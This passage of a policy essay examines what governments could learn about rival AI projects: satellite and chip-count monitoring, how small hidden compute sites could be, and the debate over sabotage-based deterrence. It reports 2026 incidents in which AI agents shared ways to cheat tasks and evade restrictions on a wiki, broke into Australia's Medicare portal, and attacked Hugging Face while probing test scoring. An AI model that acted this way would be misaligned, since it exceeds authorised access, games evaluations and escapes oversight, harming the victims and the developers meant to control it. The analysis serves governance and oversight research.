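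Khamenei's location was not a reason for the war either. Trump said on 1 March that the strikes were necessary to remove an "imminent nuclear threat", and at the Senate hearing Gabbard declined to say whether there had been one. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* argues that intelligence decided the timing of the attack but had little influence on the policy behind it. The attack went ahead, for example, even though the CIA had warned that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards could replace Khamenei.

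### Were the claims true, and did they set the date?

Israel was probably right in its central factual claim about 2025, that Iranian scientists were doing research that would have shortened the path to a bomb. American agencies had reached that view in 2024 and kept it while rejecting the more alarming conclusion. The claim that the work sped up at the end of 2024 is plausible, and Albright thought American analysts accepted something like it, but there is no public evidence to check it against.

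The claims about hidden nuclear material and a meeting with the missile commanders remain unverified. Both became public through one source's description of a dossier, and an expert on the subject had not heard of either. They deserve little weight until inspectors or documents support them.

The Israeli army overstated its evidence when it claimed "unequivocal proof" that Iran was working to acquire nuclear weapons in the near future. Israel's own officials did not think that Khamenei had ordered a bomb. Netanyahu's estimate of a few months to a year was reasonable as the time Iran could have taken to build a crude device after such an order. But he presented it as the time left before Iran would have a weapon unless Israel stopped it, which assumed an order that nobody had found.

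The new evidence did not determine when Israel struck. Israel had ordered preparations before the reported acceleration, and by March it had decided to strike by June. It did not strike on the first date it planned because of Trump's talks. Israel put scientists on its target list because of the reports about them, which also helped persuade allies.

The intelligence may also have mattered inside Israel. The Economist reports that it spurred the security establishment to support an attack at that point. If Netanyahu needed the support of his generals and intelligence chiefs to go to war, and the January warning won them over, the attack might have come later without the warning, or not at all. Minutes of the meetings held between January and March 2025 could settle this.

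## What one government could find out about another's AI project

Israel and the United States disagreed about what Iran's scientists intended, but both knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had, because inspectors had measured it. In an AI project, the closest equivalent to uranium is the specialised chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws this comparison, and the deterrence by sabotage it describes requires governments to watch one another's projects. Outsiders can count chips, at least roughly. But uranium enriched to 60 percent has few civilian uses, so a stock of it is some evidence of its owner's plans. A stock of AI chips is weaker evidence, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next.

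### What outsiders can see

Developers keep these chips in data centres, which are large and hot. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a catalogue of the biggest, and in late November 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts start from news reports, company statements and building permits, then search satellite pictures for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

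Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power a site can use. Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the power supply and the number of chips. For one Google building in Nebraska, this gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

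The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. On 5 March 2026 a crane still stood over one building and no vapour rose from its cooling towers. By 12 May cars were parked outside and the cooling fans were turning, which shows in satellite pictures as coloured smears. The analysts could therefore date the opening to within about ten weeks. They estimate that in August 2026 the whole site could do as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They learned from a local government notice that construction of the next building was complete.

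Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 percent. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary smaller data centres that nobody has tried to hide. Coverage is thinnest in China, where a Western government would most want to look. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier edition of the catalogue were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. An intelligence service with its own satellites should find more sites.

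Chip sales provide a second count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's figures, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total stock of chips but argues that the American government cannot know how China uses them without information about the customers.

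Outsiders can also watch whom a developer hires and test the models it releases. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, two of which include monitoring where researchers work. It would be suspicious if specialists suddenly moved to an obscure institute, though it would not show what they had achieved. Testing a released model gives much better evidence of what the developer can do, but it shows only the minimum, since the developer may have a stronger model it has not released.

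### How small a hidden site could be

Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for classifying satellite images found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all the smaller ones. Large sites are easier to identify because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

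How much a hidden site matters depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. Several proposed agreements would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach them, assuming for illustration that its chips ran at 40 percent of an H100's peak speed.

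| Size of hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |

A government that can find every site of 10,000 chips has little to fear from the smaller sites it misses if training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP. But if it takes only 10²⁴, a site too small for satellites to recognise could train one in about two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing a dangerous model needs, so a search that is good enough today may not be good enough later.

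These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult. They also warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A large AI project is hard to hide partly because it uses so much electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. But some naval reactors produce that much, so a state might generate the power in secret. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, two years from now a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need about 4 megawatts instead of 10.

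In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) add that current methods would struggle to find underwater data centres, or projects that spread training over many small sites. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether underwater sites large enough to train leading models are technically feasible. Training across many sites is a more serious problem because it has been growing more successful, and each site can look like an ordinary small data centre.

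### What stays inside the developer

None of these methods shows how well a training run went. The developer tests the model as it trains, but an outsider sees only that the building is using power, which can look the same from above whether the run fails or produces a breakthrough.

Improvements to algorithms are even harder to detect. If researchers at Horinger found a way to train the same model with half the computation, their 81,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 162,000, without any new buildings or chip orders. A rival that measured the project by its electricity use would underestimate it by half and could not notice the error.

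Outsiders also cannot easily see internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company before or without releasing it publicly. The same chips might be serving paying customers or running thousands of copies of a secret model that does AI research. Automated research could speed up everything else the project does, but it leaves no separate physical trace. Even an insider would have to decide how to measure the degree of automation, since a model that writes most of a company's code may still need people to choose what to work on.

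Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that visibility into AI projects is probably high as long as training leading models requires many thousands of chips, though they warn that this could change. Their judgement is reasonable for a project's location and size but much less convincing for its results, which a government would need to know before it could say that another's project had become dangerous.

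### How a discovery could come

A government might obtain those results through espionage. Successful spying rarely becomes public, and there appears to be no well-documented case of a government learning a rival's training results this way. The nearest public example is a theft by an insider. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China. Such files would help a rival build similar hardware but reveal less about what Google's models could do.

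Leaks can reveal details of an AI project that satellites cannot observe. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, discusses the company's computing resources, its training methods and the quality of Huawei's chips. Tech Buzz China checks his claims against technical papers and supply-chain data. Such checks are needed even if the transcript is authentic, because Liang could have been mistaken or exaggerating for his audience.

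Developers also disclose results themselves. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. An outsider can verify such a proof without trusting OpenAI, so these manuscripts are unusually strong evidence of what the model could do. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts do not show when the model reached this level, how many failed attempts OpenAI left out, or whether the model is equally good at tasks whose answers are harder to check.

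A surprising release can change beliefs even when much of the evidence is already public. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's leading reasoning model on several tests, and a week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Much of the alarm was about how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to train its models. But the company had published the best-known figure, about $5.6 million for a final training run, in its December 2024 report on V3, the model underlying R1, so the January reaction lagged DeepSeek's progress by at least a month.

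Finally, an AI system's misbehaviour can expose it. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* describes how two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the internet in August 2026 for traces of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. Agents had turned the site into a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions.

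The researchers had to work out whose agents these were. About half used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither clue would have been enough alone, because anyone can choose a username and Azure has many customers. The agents were also much faster than people and focused on the kind of technical problems developers use to train and test models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published the story, which quoted unnamed employees who had known about it for weeks.

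Identifying the developer did not explain the agents' behaviour. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, the researchers had only what the agents had written on the wiki. They said the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, would probably reveal much more about their motives. OpenAI probably holds those records.

### Late detection inside the companies

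The wiki incident was one of several in 2026 in which a developer was slow to notice, or to disclose, what its systems had done. The dates for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, come from OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* and press coverage of it. The Anthropic dates come from the Anadolu Agency's report on the company's disclosure.

| Incident | Began | When the developer knew | When others knew |
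|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | April | By 30 July | 30 July, when Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI agents take over DseWiki | May | Some weeks before 4 September | Late August, when researchers found it |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | 10 September, when OpenAI told the Australian agency |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack |

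The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is the best documented case because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from these. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

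The breach happened early on 19 June, eastern Australian time, though the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated it 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company then waited until 10 September to email the agency responsible, 83 days after the breach by Australian dates. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it.

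OpenAI's email then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also ordered investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach.

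A spy who had stolen every OpenAI security report in July might well have found nothing about the Medicare incident, because OpenAI had not yet written it up. The raw logs existed, but the spy would have had to find one run among billions. The victim of an attack sometimes learns of it before the developer does. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

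These delays concern what agents did. Developers may be quicker to recognise what a new model can do, because they test for that deliberately. But they could also miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, and a rival government could learn of it from an incident before the developer did. That government would be wrong to assume the ability was new when it found out. By the time Australia heard about the Medicare agent, the evidence was almost twelve weeks old and OpenAI had begun releasing a newer model.

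### A reactor and a data centre

The al-Kibar photographs came close to settling what the reactor was for, because a reactor of that design with no power lines was useful for little except making plutonium. A photograph of the inside of a data centre would show racks of chips, but not what the chips were used for. Epoch AI notes that the sites it tracks may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models, that one site may have several users, and that the agreements between them are often secret.

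Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts out 20 percent sure that a country has a secret weapons programme. If half of the countries with such a programme would build a reactor like al-Kibar's, and only 1 percent of other countries would, finding one should raise the observer's confidence to about 93 percent. Now suppose the observer starts out 20 percent sure that a country has a secret project to build a dangerous AI model. If 95 percent of countries with such a project would have a large data centre, and 80 percent of other countries would too, finding one should raise the observer's confidence only to about 23 percent.

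Syria had to hide the building because anyone who saw inside it could guess its purpose, but an AI developer can put a secret project in a data centre that everyone knows about. Even a thorough search would miss such a project, so finding no hidden sites would not be reassuring. To learn what the chips were doing, a foreign government would need measures such as stationing inspectors there or rerunning declared training jobs, which the other state would have to agree to.

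Building an AI data centre also gives observers less warning than building a reactor. Al-Kibar took about six years to build, and its water pipeline was the last visible step before the reactor could start. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The cooling fans show when a data centre starts operating, but a dangerous model might be developed there years later, with no further construction to watch.

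The closest equivalent to the photographs would be internal test results or records of what a model had done. Analysts could check the photographs against satellite images, but they would have nothing similar to compare with a stolen spreadsheet of test scores. A government would need the model itself, or some of the model's work that could be checked independently, such as a formal proof. Either could show what the model was able to do, but not what its owner planned to do with it.

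## How a discovery could set off action against an AI project

A government that obtained such evidence might act before learning the owner's plans. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a major power would disable a rival's AI project before the rival could gain sole control of superintelligence. Such AI would surpass people in nearly every field, so the rival could use it to dominate everyone else. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear doctrine.

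Under MAIM, a government acts before it has suffered any harm, because of what it believes a rival's researchers are about to achieve. The timing of an attack would therefore depend heavily on what the attacker had learned. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, follows an attack that the victim can hardly fail to notice. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares acting early under MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme and calls it preemption. By the usual distinction it is closer to prevention, since the project might be months or years from harming anyone.

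### Where the proposal depends on timely intelligence

The sabotage would start with covert interference and cyberattacks. If the rival carried on, this could escalate to physical attacks on data centres and eventually to wider hostilities. Hendrycks has given one example of what should trigger sabotage, an "intelligence recursion" in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human direction and design their own successors. A government making this threat has to discover the research early enough to act and identify the computers involved. After an attack, it also has to find out whether the research has stopped.

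In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can reliably track a rival's AI progress. He argues that counting chips and data centres misses new algorithms and training methods, which may matter just as much. Progress may come in bursts that are over before a rival notices, and it may be spread across more laboratories than an intelligence service can follow. Spying can also make the rivalry worse, because information about a rival's progress may help the spy's own country catch up.

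Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's AI work. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal, MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM reduces it. The measures they recommend include inspections and talks about limits, which help only if the rival takes part.

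The threshold is a further difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). One condition is that the threatening side can see when the other crosses the line. Automated research does not meet this condition, because AI systems take over research gradually and a developer can always present the next step as small. The line also comes very late, since the rival may be close to superintelligence by then. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

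In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested this by taking down the American power grid. One weakness of this comparison is that a country whose power grid fails knows immediately that something has happened, but it might take months to learn that a rival's AI systems were running their own development.

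MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these far more easily. But the line would also cover a great deal of ordinary computing, so a government using force to uphold it would have to threaten projects that posed no danger yet.

### What an attack could set back

Destroying a data centre does not necessarily destroy the model trained there, because a trained model is a set of files and the developer can keep copies elsewhere. If there are copies in five places and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all five is only 59 percent. With ten copies, it falls to 35 percent. The researchers' knowledge would also survive.

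An attack would do more damage to the project's supply of computing. If the pace of a project depends on its computing, an attack that destroys a share *f* of it, which the owner needs *R* months to replace, delays the project by *f* × *R* months. (This assumes that the project still had more than *R* months to run.)

| Share of computing destroyed | Replaced in 3 months | Replaced in 6 months | Replaced in 18 months |
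|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | 5.4 months |
| 60% | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 10.8 months |
| 100% | 3 months | 6 months | 18 months |

How long the target takes to replace its lost chips matters as much as the damage. A government could move chips from commercial work to its most important project within weeks, so even a very destructive attack might delay the project only briefly. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Bombing a data centre would achieve much more if the attacker could also keep its rival from buying new chips.

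MIRI also expects sabotage to do little more than delay a project. Developers save their progress as they train a model, so they can go back to a version from before the interference. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, which it acknowledges are weak evidence, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept going.

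If sabotage causes only a delay, the threat of it may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state would then lose about as much by stopping its own project as by having it attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined rival and force it to spend heavily on protection, and might also steer it towards less alarming methods.

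That protection could make a violent attack more likely. If a project's computer security keeps foreign governments out, they can't see inside it or disrupt it covertly, so physical attack is their only remaining option. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, therefore says that anyone who wants MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. Barnett and Scher describe a narrow target, with security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get in. It is hard to see how a company could deliberately aim for that.

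Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection and a refusal to negotiate, taken together, as confirmation of hostile intent. But a company has good reason to protect its models from criminals and from employees who might steal its secrets, and a foreign government could mistake these precautions for preparations to win a race.

MAIM relies on AI projects staying vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, instead recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival has less reason to launch one. The idea comes from the nuclear rivalry, in which weapons that could survive a first strike made striking first less attractive. Resilience should discourage a cautious attacker, which would need stronger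 evidence to justify an attack that was unlikely to work. It would not reassure a government that believed its survival was at stake, and such a government might respond with a bigger attack.

### What leaders would have to believe

In an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for the risk of war than how fast it is actually advancing. Before attacking, leaders must believe that a rival's AI is dangerous enough to fight over and that an attack is a good way to deal with it. China's leaders might decide against an attack even if the United States were clearly winning. They might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal the results and put them to better use.

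In another 2025 RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, condenses its answer to "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials need to understand what AI may soon be able to do, but the better they understand it, the more reason they may see to attack a rival who is about to have it.

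RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge. Past cases support both possibilities. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on mistaken intelligence but chose not to strike Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007.

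Arnold worries that two uncertain governments might each think the other suspects it of being close to superintelligence and is about to attack, and so decide to attack first. A discovery could start this even if it was wrong, as could a rumour that a rival had made one.

Both countries have nuclear weapons, which gives them a reason for restraint. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts that AGI could reliably destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a surprise attack or provide a perfect defence against them. If he is right, a country that loses the race can still protect itself from invasion and resist coercion, so it has less reason to risk a war to stop the winner. This would restrain leaders only if they believed it, and a government that had just discovered a rival's large lead might not.

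Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as intended. They also imply, though Delaney does not say so, about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That dangerous outcome is two-thirds as likely as the successful one, although these figures all rest on one person's guesses.

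### Stolen test results that show a large lead

Suppose an intelligence service steals a table of internal test results from a rival's leading laboratory, and the scores are far above those of any model in the service's own country.

The service has only just seen the table, but the laboratory may have had its lead for some time. Analysts first need to establish when the laboratory ran the tests and whether it has already put the model to work. They then need to judge what the scores prove. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that the table is genuine. If it is, they think it 80 percent likely that the tests measured real ability rather than, for example, recall of answers the model had seen in training. If both are true, they think it 30 percent likely that the lead is large enough to threaten their country's security. They should then put the probability of that threat at about 22 percent,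 and a leader who hears only that they are 90 percent sure of the document could make a terrible mistake.

At 22 percent, a government that considers a mistaken attack and a missed danger equally bad should not attack. If it considers a missed danger five times as bad, its threshold is about 17 percent, so by the simple rule it should attack unless it can check further.

Specialists could judge within days or weeks whether the table fit what they already knew, but finding a second source might take months. Running the model would be a much better check. But MIRI points out that developers can improve a model considerably after training, for example by giving it better tools, so even a direct test might understate what the rival could do with it.

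Allies would probably accept the scores more readily than the conclusion drawn from them, much as American officials in 2007 accepted the evidence about the reactor but disagreed about bombing it. An ally might agree with Fearon that nuclear weapons make even a large lead tolerable. Sharing the table could also expose the spy who obtained it.

A strike would do little to reduce this danger. The model in the table already exists and its owner has had time to copy it, so bombing the data centre would mainly delay the next model. If spies can reach the test results, they may also be able to steal the model itself, which could close much of the gap without an attack. Delaney notes that a country with fewer chips might still be unable to compete, even with the same model.

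### A leaked account of automated AI research

An employee might leak a memo saying that AI systems do most of a laboratory's research and that people rarely intervene. That claim comes closest to the trigger Hendrycks proposed, but it is much harder to check than the test results.

The memo might not make clear whether people still choose what to study. Its author may know about only one team, or may want to alarm the public. Even an accurate memo would show how the laboratory works but not how much faster it is progressing. Investigators could interview former employees and look for an unusual run of new results, but satellites would not help. Confirming the memo could easily take months.

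A government might not have that long. Suppose the memo reaches it 83 days after the research became fully automated, which is how long Australia waited to hear about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal. If the laboratory needs a year from full automation to reach superintelligence, about nine months remain. If it needs six months, a little over three remain, roughly as long as Washington spent on verification and debate over al-Kibar. If it needs two months, the memo arrives about three weeks too late. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the longer estimates, while their critic David Abecassis thinks the process might take only days or weeks. Nobody has observed this process from start to finish, so a government would have to choose a deadline without knowing which estimate was right.

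An attack would achieve more in this case because automated research needs computing power continuously. Losing 60 percent of that power would slow the work at once, though the laboratory could resume from its saved models when it found new chips. The situation is dangerous because the evidence is hard to check, the deadline might be very close, and an attack could plausibly help.

Allies would disagree about how much automation was too much, since governments have no agreed measure of it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country's allies would have reason to fear its automated research, because they too would suffer if its developers lost control of the resulting AI. An ally of the United States could therefore side with China in demanding that an American laboratory stop.

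It would also be hard to tell whether the memo had determined the timing of an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect military cyber units to prepare disruptions against rival data centres as part of their normal work. A government could use the leak to justify a plan it had made long before. Israel had similarly ordered preparations to attack Iran before the reported speed-up in Iranian research. Settling the question would require knowing what the government had ordered before it read the memo.

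### An undeclared data centre

For the last case, suppose two rivals have promised to declare their large data centres, and one finds a site that the other left off its list. Satellite pictures could confirm within days that the building existed, but they could not show what it was for. It might run a secret AI project, do ordinary computing for the army, or belong to a company that filed the wrong form.

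After the discovery, officials would immediately ask what else the rival had hidden, and the likely answer depends on how good the search was. Suppose there are 100 cases in which a rival has undeclared sites. In 90, the rival has one site, perhaps through carelessness, and in the other 10 it has ten sites as part of a secret programme. If the search finds each site only 10 percent of the time, it will find exactly one site in 9 of the 90 careless cases and in about 4 of the 10 secret programmes. Finding exactly one site therefore raises the chance of a secret programme from 10 percent to about 30 percent. If the search finds each site 70 percent of the time, it would almost never find only one site out of ten, so finding only one nearly rules out a secret programme.

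A poor search therefore makes the discovery more frightening and the attack less useful. If the rival does have ten hidden sites, bombing the one the search found leaves nine. The attack would also prompt the rival to hide those nine better.

Allies would probably agree that the site existed but argue about whether the rival had concealed it deliberately. They would have an obvious alternative to force, because the existing agreement would let them demand a visit. A nine-month wait, like the one at Kumchang-ri, would give a rival ample time to move the chips out, so an inspection agreement for AI would need to provide access within days.

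### What could take the place of a strike

Inspection suits the undeclared data centre best, because inspectors would have a particular building to visit. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres, and argue that the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept these measures. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American policy institute, rejects the comparison with arms control altogether, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability used across a whole economy, not a class of weapons that can be counted and capped. It adds that China is behind in several important areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down.

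Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that inspectors would have trouble getting in because military and civilian AI are often identical, and telling them apart would require seeing a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. If they worked, these standards could help with the undeclared data centre, but they would do little about the leaked memo, because automated research in an ordinary commercial laboratory can be alarming without being military.

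Independent evaluators working inside AI companies could answer that kind of question much faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed this arrangement, and Anthropic committed to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, six American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an agreement with President Trump that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, NDTV Profit reported.

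There is already some evidence that outsiders can learn more when a company gives them access. METR, which evaluates AI models, had such access when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. On 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, it reported that around 700 agents had taken part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. The researchers who found the agents on DseWiki had no such access and could say much less about why the agents acted as they did.

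An evaluator is useful to a foreign government, though, only as far as that government trusts its reports. China would have little reason to believe an American auditor chosen by an American company, and the United States would have little reason to believe a Chinese company's auditor. Evaluators could help in an international crisis only if both governments had accepted them beforehand and the companies had agreed on what the evaluators could tell foreigners. They might still shorten the detection lag at home, so that a government knew what its own companies were doing when a rival asked.

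Governments set up direct channels so that they can ask each other questions. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios described the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names may not matter much, but it suggests that the two governments had not settled what they would discuss.

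An incident channel would help most when neither side wanted the incident. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital in the other, both governments would want to establish quickly that nobody had ordered it. But a government suspected of having a secret lead might have a strong reason to lie, so it would have to back up its denial with something the other government could check, such as a visit by inspectors or a test of the model.

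A channel also does not solve the commitment problem, which is central to the theory of preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider such a war particularly plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They propose avoiding the race through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, since racing makes the other side more likely to race too. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Both approaches would have to begin well before a discovery, because it is hard to believe a promise of restraint from a government that has just been caught hiding something.

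In early October 2026 the channel between Washington and Beijing was less than two weeks old, and their next exchange was due by November. To avoid a repeat of OpenAI's unread email to Australia, each government would need to name someone who answers at any hour and has the authority to find out what a private laboratory is doing.
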